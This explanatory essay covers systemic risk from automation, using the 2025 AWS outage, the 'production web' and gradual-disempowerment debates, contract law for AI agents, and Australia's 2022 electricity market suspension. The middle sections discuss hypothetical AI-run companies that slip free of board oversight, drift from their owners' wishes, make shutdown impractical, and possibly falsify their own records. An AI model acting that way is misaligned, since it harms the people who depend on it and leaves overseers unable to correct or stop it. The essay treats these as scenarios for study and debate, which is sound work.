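A shared computer service can link industries that don't trade with each other. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted companies that use its data centres in Northern Virginia, even though the data centres still had power. The fault began when two copies of the same automated program interfered with each other.

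AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the disruption happened. DynamoDB is a database that many other programs rely on, and they find its address through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly generates a plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, each in a separate location, apply these plans independently so that the system keeps working if one copy fails.

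One of the copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the second copy then deleted because of its age. This left the directory with no address for the database, and none of the copies could repair the entry.

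| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The address disappears, and programs can't connect to the database |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address, but the software that manages AWS's servers has so much work waiting that it makes no progress |
| 5:28 am | After engineers limit new requests and restart parts of this software, new servers can start again, but their network settings arrive late |
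| 6:52 am | Monitoring shows that automatic health checks are failing for servers whose settings haven't arrived, so the system is removing working equipment from service |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off the automatic removal |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Restoring the address took about two and a half hours, and recovering from the consequences took almost 12 more. AWS had no established procedure for clearing the backlog on its servers. As with a power grid, repairing the original fault did not by itself restart everything it had stopped.

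ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. People who called companies that used Amazon's call centre software heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. The price of a database is a poor measure of what a company loses without it, just as an industry's share of sales understates the damage from a large shock.

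Buffers helped some customers. Servers already running kept working, and customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use those copies, although updates between regions were delayed.

Automation caused the outage and made recovery harder, as Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concludes. But AWS can't simply go back to manual work, because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of directory entries. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit how much equipment a failed health check could remove from service.

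The same kind of outage could interrupt machine-to-machine trade. If a plant's purchasing agent, its supplier's sales agent and a carrier's booking system all ran in one cloud region, the plant could lose all three at once, even if they came from different vendors.

### Does automation remove buffers?

Automation could make such failures worse by removing the buffers that absorb them. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* notes that companies usually become more efficient by holding less stock, shortening lead times or using fewer suppliers. The paper doesn't test whether automation has this effect, but the arithmetic of stock control gives a reason to expect it.

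A plant that uses 10 drums of solvent a day might keep 20 spare drums because its forecasts are often wrong. If better software halves the forecast errors, the plant can keep 10 spare drums and handle ordinary variation just as well. But if a port closure stops deliveries for three days, the spare stock lasts one day instead of two.

An optimisation program also includes only the costs its owner has entered. The solvent dealer in the first section had a profit of $4 and a storage cost of $1 per drum, so its target was to cover demand 80% of the time. If each missing drum also cost the dealer's customers $15, the best target for the dealer and customers combined would be 95%. A human manager would have the same reason to ignore the customers' losses, so the problem existed before automation.

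Automation can also increase buffers. Auto-bidders help battery owners make money, which gives them a reason to build more batteries. In Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment, most of the AI agents ordered too much extra stock.

### Can faster rerouting replace them?

Companies can sometimes work around a failure by finding new partners. An early version of the Japanese earthquake study by Carvalho and colleagues found that companies with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. People arranged those links, and software agents could probably contact more suppliers in less time. Korkali and colleagues' simulations also support fast automated control, at least for electricity. But automatic rerouting has risks, as when the AWS health checks took working equipment out of service when it was most needed.

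Rerouting also requires other suppliers to have spare capacity. Suppose three refiners can each make 100 drums of solvent a day and normally sell 80. If one fails, the other two can make 40 more between them, half of what is missing. If optimisation had raised normal sales to 95 drums each, the other two could replace only 10 of the missing 95. Faster agents could allocate those 10 drums sooner, but they could not increase the supply.

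Fast rerouting and buffers work best together. Electricity markets pay some plants to keep capacity ready for emergencies, but a solvent refiner usually has to pay for idle capacity itself.

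## Could machine-run companies form an economy beyond human control?

Some researchers worry that automated companies could keep running and using land, water and energy after people want them to stop. In Texas and in the AWS outage, by contrast, people wanted the machines to start working again.

### From the ascended economy to the production web

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. These changes increase its profits. Then an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company. Finally, the company stops supplying drivers and makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Alexander calls an economy of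 such companies an ascended economy.

He also reduced the idea to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. They could keep trading with each other even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so every company should serve a human customer, directly or indirectly. But if each company in a chain of 100 were 99% faithful to what its customer wanted, and the errors compounded, the company furthest from the human customer would be only 37% faithful to what that person wanted.

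In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, competition instead leads machine-run companies to supply one another without needing humans. Critch calls the resulting network a production web and tells several versions of the story.

| Step | Main version | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Automation spreads | Software takes over management, and companies that don't use it fall behind | Software takes over engineering first |
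| The loop closes | Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. With robot-run factories, they need nothing from outside | |
| Oversight falls behind | The companies switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors little to follow | Banks automate to keep up. Countries with loose rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline |
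| Objections fail | Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court | A shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them |
| People lose control | The facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't | |

### Why aligning one company may not be enough

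The versions differ in who takes each step, but they end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue even if someone interferes with a step, and agent-agnostic because different people or machines can play each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

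In the production web, competition keeps the process going because companies that retain human managers lose business to faster rivals. Shutting down one company or making its AI safe doesn't remove that pressure. Critch wants researchers to make individual systems safer and to find ways for companies to compete less and cooperate more.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar pressure. When a company automates jobs, the workers it replaces have less to spend, and every company in the industry loses sales. Suppose replacing a worker saves a company $70, before the cost of reorganising the work, and costs the industry $35 in lost sales. In an industry of ten equal companies, each bears only $3.50 of that loss. A company acting alone will therefore automate any job that costs less than $66.50 to reorganise, but if the ten decided jointly, their limit would be $35. The gap grows with the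 number of companies. In one illustrative case with a very large number, companies automate twice as much as they would jointly choose.

This model deals with lost sales, not the loss of human control. But a company that drops human oversight is in a similar position, because it keeps the benefit of working faster while the risk falls on everyone, including itself.

### Why would the profits stop reaching people?

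Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), raised the best-known objection in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why any of these companies would aim to maximise production. He argued that competition explains why an AI serving its shareholders would produce and invest as hard as its rivals, but doesn't determine how it would use the proceeds, which it would spend as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, such an AI would work to secure them, just as it secures electricity for its factories. If competition became dangerous, the machines could negotiate agreements to limit it.

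A company that pays out profits might still lose to one that reinvests everything. Christiano thought looking after people would take very few resources, and Alexander's loop shows when that is true. Suppose 100 robots produce 400 tonnes of steel a year, each new robot takes 10 tonnes of it, and a fifth of the original robots wear out each year. If all the steel goes into robots, the companies build 40, lose 20 and end the year with 120. If people take 1% of the steel, the companies end the year with 119.6.

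After a century, companies that gave people 1% would be 28% smaller than those that gave nothing. Those that gave 10% would be about a thirtieth of the size. Companies could therefore give people a small share without falling far behind, and that share could still make people rich. At this rate of growth, 1% of the steel would exceed the entire original output within 26 years. A large share would be hard to sustain if the biggest companies can push out the others.

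Critch replied that an AI chief executive might be loyal at first and check its plans with the board. But the board would find these meetings slow and tell it to skip them so that the company could keep up with rivals. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they would fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law makes such agreements harder. He expects companies to agree on simple aims, such as production, but not on complex ones, such as protecting human values. The agents in the vending simulations fit this pattern so far, since they quickly agreed on a simple aim, a minimum price.

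Christiano answered that an AI is misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. In his view, the scenario is only as dangerous as the individual systems in it. Carl Shulman, another commenter, added that a few powerful governments have authority over most of the relevant companies, and that truthful AI advisers would warn those governments of the danger. Critch was not persuaded, and estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

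Much of this disagreement is about how much work it takes to check a decision. Nobody could approve every five-minute dispatch instruction, so Critch is probably right that boards will stop approving fast decisions. But a board has much more time to decide what to do with a year's profits. It could let software sign every contract and still demand a yearly cash dividend, which is easy to verify.

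Christiano's objection is therefore strong for shareholders' money, provided the AI obeys, but weaker for harms that don't show up in the accounts. One commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by doing things that poison its own shareholders. The objection also offers little to people who own no shares.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in 2025, calling it gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work. Once machines do that work better, people lose their wages and their role in economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and states have less reason to respond to their citizens.

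Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but points out that some will still own capital and receive income from it, which governments could tax. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people rather than lost by all humans. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

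Defenders of the argument reply that companies and other institutions deploy most AI, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to. They also doubt that people could easily keep a share of the whole economy by owning index funds while technology radically changed it.

Davidson also tried to work out how everyone could lose power, and found the result more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more decisions to flawed AI get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. More careful people use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

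Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but none that slows it, such as people organising against the loss of their livelihoods. Regulators took two years after the first of the data centre disconnections in Virginia to order mandatory standards, which suggests that people do respond, but slowly.

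### Models of machines that make machines

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy with no human workers or managers. The economy has a fixed supply of natural resources and a list of production processes, and its goal is to maximise the market value of what people buy. Goods that only machines use have no market price, so the model assigns them shadow prices. Following Kantorovich, McAllester shows that no small change can improve production if and only if, at these prices, every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

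Alexander's two companies would fail this test. Suppose they occupy land that could grow $100 of food a year, and they use up all the steel and robots they make. Whatever the price of steel, they have nothing left over to pay for the land, so together they lose $100 a year. They could keep going only if someone subsidised them, or if they already owned the land and ignored what else it could produce.

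McAllester's economy serves people only in proportion to what they can spend. He acknowledges this and suggests that purchases would better reflect human values if everyone had the same basic income. His result also describes a single moment, so it does not show whether the economy would keep serving people as it changed.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model how such an economy could go wrong over time. Machines use a limited supply of electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Software determines how each machine divides its output, and the new machines inherit that software. In the best outcome, each machine makes exactly one replacement and everything else goes to people. If a small error made some machines produce 1% more machines and fewer consumer goods, and nothing held them back, they would double in number relative to the others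 in about 70 generations.

If buyers could see exactly what the software does, the price of the faulty machines would fall, and companies would run them less until they disappeared. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, small errors are hard to detect. An error of size *ε* speeds up copying roughly in proportion to *ε*, while the market's penalty shrinks much faster as *ε* gets smaller. Suppose the penalty is 10*ε*². A 20% error then brings a 40% penalty and disappears, but a 1% error brings only a 0.1% penalty and spreads. Further small errors can then build on it.

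Ely and Szentes prove that unless the software is perfectly transparent, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The proof holds for any imperfect signal, but it doesn't show how fast the economy would reach that outcome. If an error gives an advantage of 0.01%, the faulty machines need almost 7,000 generations to double relative to the others. The model also leaves out any government or software developer that might notice the falling supply of consumer goods and replace the software. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that competition need not favour selfish AI while people choose which systems to copy, because people can choose obedient ones. But they agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

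An expanding machine economy also has to pay for its own growth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define *automation breakaway* as the point at which savings from machine income cover the investment that further automation requires. Suppose the owners of machines and AI earn 50 of an economy's total income of 100 and save 40% of their share, and further automation requires an investment of 22. The owners save 20, so the other 2 must come from workers' savings. If automation raises the owners' income to 60, they save 24, which covers the whole investment even if total income falls to 98.

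Breakaway doesn't by itself mean a loss of human control, because people can still own the machines. But it would remove one source of workers' influence, since they could no longer slow automation by refusing to save or invest.

### Could the loop close physically?

The two-company example assumed that robots need only steel. Real robots also need chips, motors, electricity and repairs, and the companies that supply these need inputs of their own.

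In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the method uses tables of what industries buy from each other and treats labour as free. Binder thinks the estimate holds even under heavy regulation, and doesn't see scarce raw materials as a hard barrier.

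*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that once AI can do all mental work, robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about every year. Before that stage, AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The essay roughly breaks this gain down into a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more people doing manual work.

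According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 20 years, compared with just over three if the number doubles every year. The six-year figure doesn't measure how fast robots can reproduce themselves, because people did much of the work of making and installing them. The essay predicts that industry will expand later and more slowly than AI software, partly because robot technology improves more slowly and robots take longer to make more robots.

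Energy could also limit how fast factories multiply, as a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out for those that run on solar power. If building a factory and its solar panels takes as much energy as the panels produce in two years, the factory could not double in less than about 1.4 years, even if it used all its power to expand.

As of late 2026, software makes a large share of the decisions in some of the industries a closed loop would need, but people still do essential physical work in all of them.

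| Input | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Set the output of power stations every few minutes | Repair lines and restart the grid after a blackout |
| Chips | Move wafers and schedule work inside the factory | Design and maintain the equipment, certify suppliers and decide where to build |
| Ore | Drive trucks at some large mines | Supervise the trucks from a distance and repair them |
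| Maintenance | Detect many faults | Make most repairs |

These inputs are complementary, so a network that makes 99 of the 100 things it needs is not closed. Advanced chips are probably among the hardest to add. Making them requires lithography machines that print extremely fine patterns, and essentially all the most advanced of these machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on many specialised suppliers of its own. If people stopped supplying chips, existing machines could run for years on the ones they had, so the network would stop growing long before it stopped operating. Cutting off its electricity would stop it quickly.

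AI is closer to taking over the mental work than the physical work. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. So the early steps of Critch's story, in which software replaces managers and engineers, could happen well before companies can build and repair everything they need without people.

### Trade, dependence and control

Critch's story combines three claims that don't have to be true together: machines trade without people, people depend on that trade, and people can't change it.

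The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal traded without asking their owners, but nobody depended on them for anything important. Millions of Australians depend on a program that matches bids for electricity, but people still write its rules and can suspend the market. Even an economy run by people can be hard for them to change. Governments have known for decades that burning coal warms the climate, yet companies still burn billions of tonnes a year.

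"People can't change it" can also mean either that people have no way to stop the machines or that they have a way but might be unable to live with the result. In the version of Critch's story where a shutdown would mean civil war, much of the problem is that people need what the companies supply. That dependence could develop long before the loop closes. A closed loop would make matters worse, because people could no longer slow the machines by withholding parts or repairs.

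How serious the dependence is depends partly on whether supplies would last until people could take over. Suppose automated companies supply a city's food, the city has three weeks of food in stock, and people would need twelve weeks to get warehouses and deliveries working again without the companies' software. The city could switch off the software, but it would run out of food nine weeks before deliveries resumed. To switch it off safely, the city would need nine more weeks of stock, or enough trained people and working trucks to take over within three weeks.

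## Who is bound by machine-made contracts, and who can halt them

Switching off a purchasing agent doesn't cancel the orders it has already placed. If a city shut down the software that manages its food supply, its warehouse operators could still owe money on thousands of contracts that no person had read.

### Contracts that no person has read

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, which show that both sides intend to be bound. A program has no intentions in the legal sense, so it was unclear whether two programs could make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, settled this for most of the United States. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, lets programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware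 of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The necessary intention comes from the people who programmed and used the software.

The drafters were thinking of electronic data interchange between companies such as a carmaker and its supplier. They also foresaw programs that learn and change their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the law to such programs.

UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers AI and machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024) but has no force until a country enacts it. Under its text and guide, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it, its terms are in computer code, or its price follows a changing data feed (UNCITRAL, 2025).

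Under the Model Law, an agent's actions are also attributed to the person who uses it to perform them, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. If several companies are involved, a court can consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The agent can't be a party itself, because UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools. A Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* recounts.

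### An order a hundred times too large

Suppose a plant needs 50 drums of solvent, but its AI agent orders 5,000 at $100 each. The dealer's agent accepts within a second and buys the extra 4,950 drums from a producer at $80 each. The plant's manager notices the mistake the next morning. The order binds the plant unless the plant finds a legal ground for undoing it.

The plant can most easily get out of a mistaken order if the companies agreed on a safeguard beforehand, such as requiring the dealer to confirm any order above 500 drums. Under the American statute, if the plant followed the agreed procedure and the dealer didn't, the plant can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. This covers errors in transmission, such as software that turns 50 into 5,000 when it sends the order. If the agent itself set the quantity at 5,000 because it misread a forecast,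 the general law of mistake probably applies.

A person who types 5,000 by accident on a supplier's website has more protection. If the site gave no chance to correct the error, the buyer can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods unused. The statute doesn't extend this right to errors made by the buyer's own software.

Under the general law of mistake, a lot depends on what the dealer knew. The Model Law has an optional article that prevents the dealer from relying on the order if the plant could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and the dealer knew or should have known that. A dealer that has shipped 50 drums a month for two years would struggle to explain why 5,000 seemed normal. A new supplier would have a better case, as would a dealer that received the order just after a storm warning, when many customers were stocking up.

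A smaller error could be harder to undo. AI agents over-ordered in Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment, and a company that knows by how much could hardly argue that an order three times too large was unforeseeable, so it would probably have to pay.

If only the dealer's program saw the order, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in 2020, in a case Pinsent Masons recounts. A technical fault had led the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine to settle trades between the trading firm B2C2 and two other customers at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. It found that he had not been trying to profit from other people's mistakes, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling. One judge disagreed and would have asked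 what a reasonable trader would have thought of those prices.

The programmer's state of mind is a workable test for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody who built a language model decided how it should respond to an order for 5,000 drums. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions, then left the matter to judges. The American Arbitration Association warned in 2026 that existing contract and agency law does not fit autonomous agents, according to Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*. The association earns its money settling disputes outside court, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the Singapore case does show a gap in existing law.

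### Who bears the loss

Suppose the 4,950 surplus drums can be resold for $60 each. If the order stands, the plant pays $100 each for drums worth $60, and the dealer keeps its usual margin of $20.

| What happened | Plant | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer queries the order before buying from the producer | No loss | No loss |
| The dealer should have noticed the error, but has already bought the drums | No loss | Loses $99,000 |
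| The dealer had no reason to notice the error | Loses $198,000 | Gains $99,000 |

Undoing the plant's order doesn't undo the dealer's purchase from the producer, because that is a separate contract. The producer may have had no reason to suspect a mistake, since a dealer with many customers could need 5,000 drums. An error that is obvious to the first supplier becomes harder to spot at each step up the chain. Dealers therefore have good reason to check unusual orders before passing them on, even if the check takes an hour.

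The plant may have a claim against the company that supplied its agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other laws, and Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* mentions product liability, negligence and breach of contract as possible grounds. But many software contracts cap damages. If the cap is one year's fees of $20,000, the plant recovers only about a tenth of its loss.

A spending limit that the dealer can see would be more useful. If the agent carried a signed mandate to spend up to $10,000, like the mandates in Google's payment protocol, the dealer could hardly claim to have relied on an order for $500,000.

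Suppliers may also be able to keep agents off their websites. In March 2026 an American court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been buying from Amazon for its users. The court held that a user's permission does not override a merchant's ban, according to Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*. PYMNTS reports that the case has gone to a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a plant's agent could need permission from every supplier whose website it uses.

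### Registration, identity and someone answerable

A dealer can enforce a contract only if it knows whose agent placed the order. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that states had to create legal identity for people and companies. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could collect taxes, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. No system of legal identity exists yet for AI agents.

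Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is accountable for everything it does. But they point out that few laws hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may have no reliable way to limit how it does so. The Model Law reduces this problem between the parties to a contract by attributing even unexpected orders to the user, but it does not help outsiders, such as a town that loses its water because an agent upstream sold a farm's return flow.

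Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it does a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. But if an agent with $50,000 owes the dealer $198,000, the dealer loses the other $148,000. The law would therefore need to require the agent to have enough assets or insurance to cover its likely debts.

Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in fields such as critical infrastructure, and records of agents' past behaviour. Records would help companies avoid unreliable agents, but Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify them. They ask, too, whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be blacklisted forever.

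Registration could be expensive if it covered every copy of an agent. A company that starts 1,000 short-lived agents a day would pay about $1.8 million a year at $5 per registration. It would be much cheaper to register the company once and let it issue signed identifiers to its agents, much as websites use certificates to prove their identity. But the public register would then contain less information about what each agent is allowed to do.

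Enforcement across borders is harder. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. This helps a dealer whose foreign customer agreed to arbitration and then refuses to pay, but not a regulator that wants to shut down an agent running abroad. Owners could also register their agents wherever the rules are loosest, as many shipowners do with their ships. Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships, and trading platforms could turn away agents from registers they don't trust. But a country may be unwilling to turn away an agent that sells it something essential.

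### Nine days without an electricity market

When an agent's decisions have to stop, knowing who is answerable for it doesn't keep supplies moving. In June 2022 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) suspended the country's main electricity market for nine days and decided itself which plants would run. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) describes how it did this.

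Prices had risen because of broken power stations, expensive fuel, little wind and sun, and high winter demand. Under the market's rules, a price cap applies when a region's average price over a week exceeds A$674 per megawatt-hour (Australian Energy Council, 2022). Queensland passed this threshold on 12 June and three other regions followed the next day. The cap was A$300, which did not cover some plants' costs. Owners then declared roughly a quarter of the mainland's generating fleet unavailable, according to a speech by AEMO's chief executive.

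AEMO ordered plants to run, and by 15 June its orders covered almost 5,000 megawatts. Staff entered these orders into the dispatch program as limits, which increasingly conflicted with each other. Staff normally have to resolve such conflicts by hand for one or two five-minute intervals a year, but this time they had to do so for about 200 intervals in three days. AEMO could suspend the market once it became impossible to run it by its rules, though not because of high prices alone. It announced the suspension at about 2 pm on 15 June.

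The Australian Energy Council, which represents power companies, argues that the market performed remarkably well until the price cap took effect. The timing supports this, since generator owners offered less power as prices approached the threshold and even less once the cap applied. But the cap didn't cause the breakdowns and fuel shortages that had made prices so high.

To take over, staff needed to know how much fuel or water each plant had left, how long it took to start, how quickly it could change output and how long it had to run once started. Every day they contacted the plants that were short of fuel. A scheduling team planned a day ahead and tried to tell owners by early afternoon what they would probably have to do the next day, so they could arrange fuel. Governments helped with fuel supplies and temporarily relaxed restrictions on some plants.

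The staff kept using the dispatch program to carry out their plan. At first, the program overrode their limits whenever it calculated that a line was overloaded or reserves were low. They gained control from about 16 June by mostly using a different kind of limit, designed for plants that fail to follow instructions. AEMO therefore had legal authority to take over before it had a reliable way to do so in the software.

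AEMO still had to pay plants, and it used a price schedule it had already published, based on prices from four weeks earlier and capped at A$300, according to its *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022). Owners with higher costs could claim compensation, according to Mondaq's *Unprecedented AEMO intervention in the NEM*, so they had less reason to withhold power.

AEMO did not have to cut off any customers against their will, although it had forecast that doing nothing would lead to shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand. AEMC (2023) attributes this to AEMO's extraordinary efforts. AEMO sometimes came close to having to cut customers off. On the evening of 17 June, for example, demand rose faster than forecast, and the grid's frequency stayed low because too few plants were ready to raise their output.

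AEMO restarted the market in stages. It ran the program's pricing in parallel for 24 hours, returned to normal prices on 23 June, and lifted the suspension at 2 pm the next day. Even then, a software fault briefly set the published prices for the frequency services to zero.

### Why a stock exchange is easier to stop

American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 15-minute halt happened four times in March 2020. Even a very short pause can help. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, about $1 trillion of share value disappeared within minutes, and Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably made the fall worse. A Chicago exchange then paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

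During a trading halt, shareholders only have to wait to sell their shares, but a power grid can't go without supply for even five seconds. When AEMO suspended trading, its staff therefore had to make the decisions previously left to the market.

People get little practice at taking over from automated systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. The Australian Energy Market Operator had never suspended the whole national electricity market before June 2022, and afterwards it recommended that companies keep training their operators for such rare events.

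The law also let AEMO direct power stations. No comparable body can ordinarily order a solvent producer, a trucking company and a cloud provider to keep serving the same factory. Even AEMO, which also runs gas markets, needed governments' help with fuel. When nobody has authority over both industries, halting one can disrupt the other, as when utilities in Texas cut electricity to gas facilities that supplied their power stations.

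### What a workable stop requires

Whether people could stop a production web depends partly on whether they have given each machine a safe default, meaning what it does once its agent stops giving instructions. Doing nothing is often a bad default, as when MANGO Arena recorded failed answers as orders of zero. Repeating last week's order would usually be safer. On a power grid, holding each plant at its last output works for only a few minutes because demand keeps changing.

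People then have to run the service by hand. Suppose a supplier's agent makes 2,000 allocation decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes for each. One person can make 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the supplier would need 42 people. If grouping customers cut the number of decisions to 200 a day, five people would be enough. The manual service therefore has to be simpler than the automated one. AEMO's staff likewise planned a day ahead instead of recreating a market that runs every five minutes.

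Those people need records of what the agents have already promised, bought and shipped. Without these records, they might order the same goods twice, like the Beer Game players who forgot about goods already on the way. The records would also help a court decide who should have noticed an error. Australia's energy regulator already accepts automatic logs as records of bidding decisions.

Finally, someone has to decide in advance who gets supplies first. Suppose homes need 25 units of water, hospitals 5 and factories 70, but only 60 are available. Cutting everyone by the same proportion would leave the hospitals with 3 units. With a priority rule, homes and hospitals get their full 30 units and the factories share the remaining 30. But if the factory group includes the power station that runs the water pumps, that station also needs priority.

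| | Electricity in Australia | Water in the Murray-Darling Basin | Factory supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Published prices and AEMO's power to direct plants | Reservoirs allow time to decide | Stock on hand, but no common fallback |
| People able to take over | Control room staff and plant owners | River operators, who already plan releases | Staff who still approve most orders |
| Records | Bids, instructions and automatic logs | Official registers, but incomplete price data | Each company keeps its own |
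| Priority rules | States list sensitive customers to protect | Critical human needs come first | Usually none, though governments can impose them in an emergency |

Factory supplies depend most on staff who could take over from an automated purchasing agent, and automation is likely to reduce their number. A company could check whether it still has enough of these staff by switching the agent off for one day every few months.
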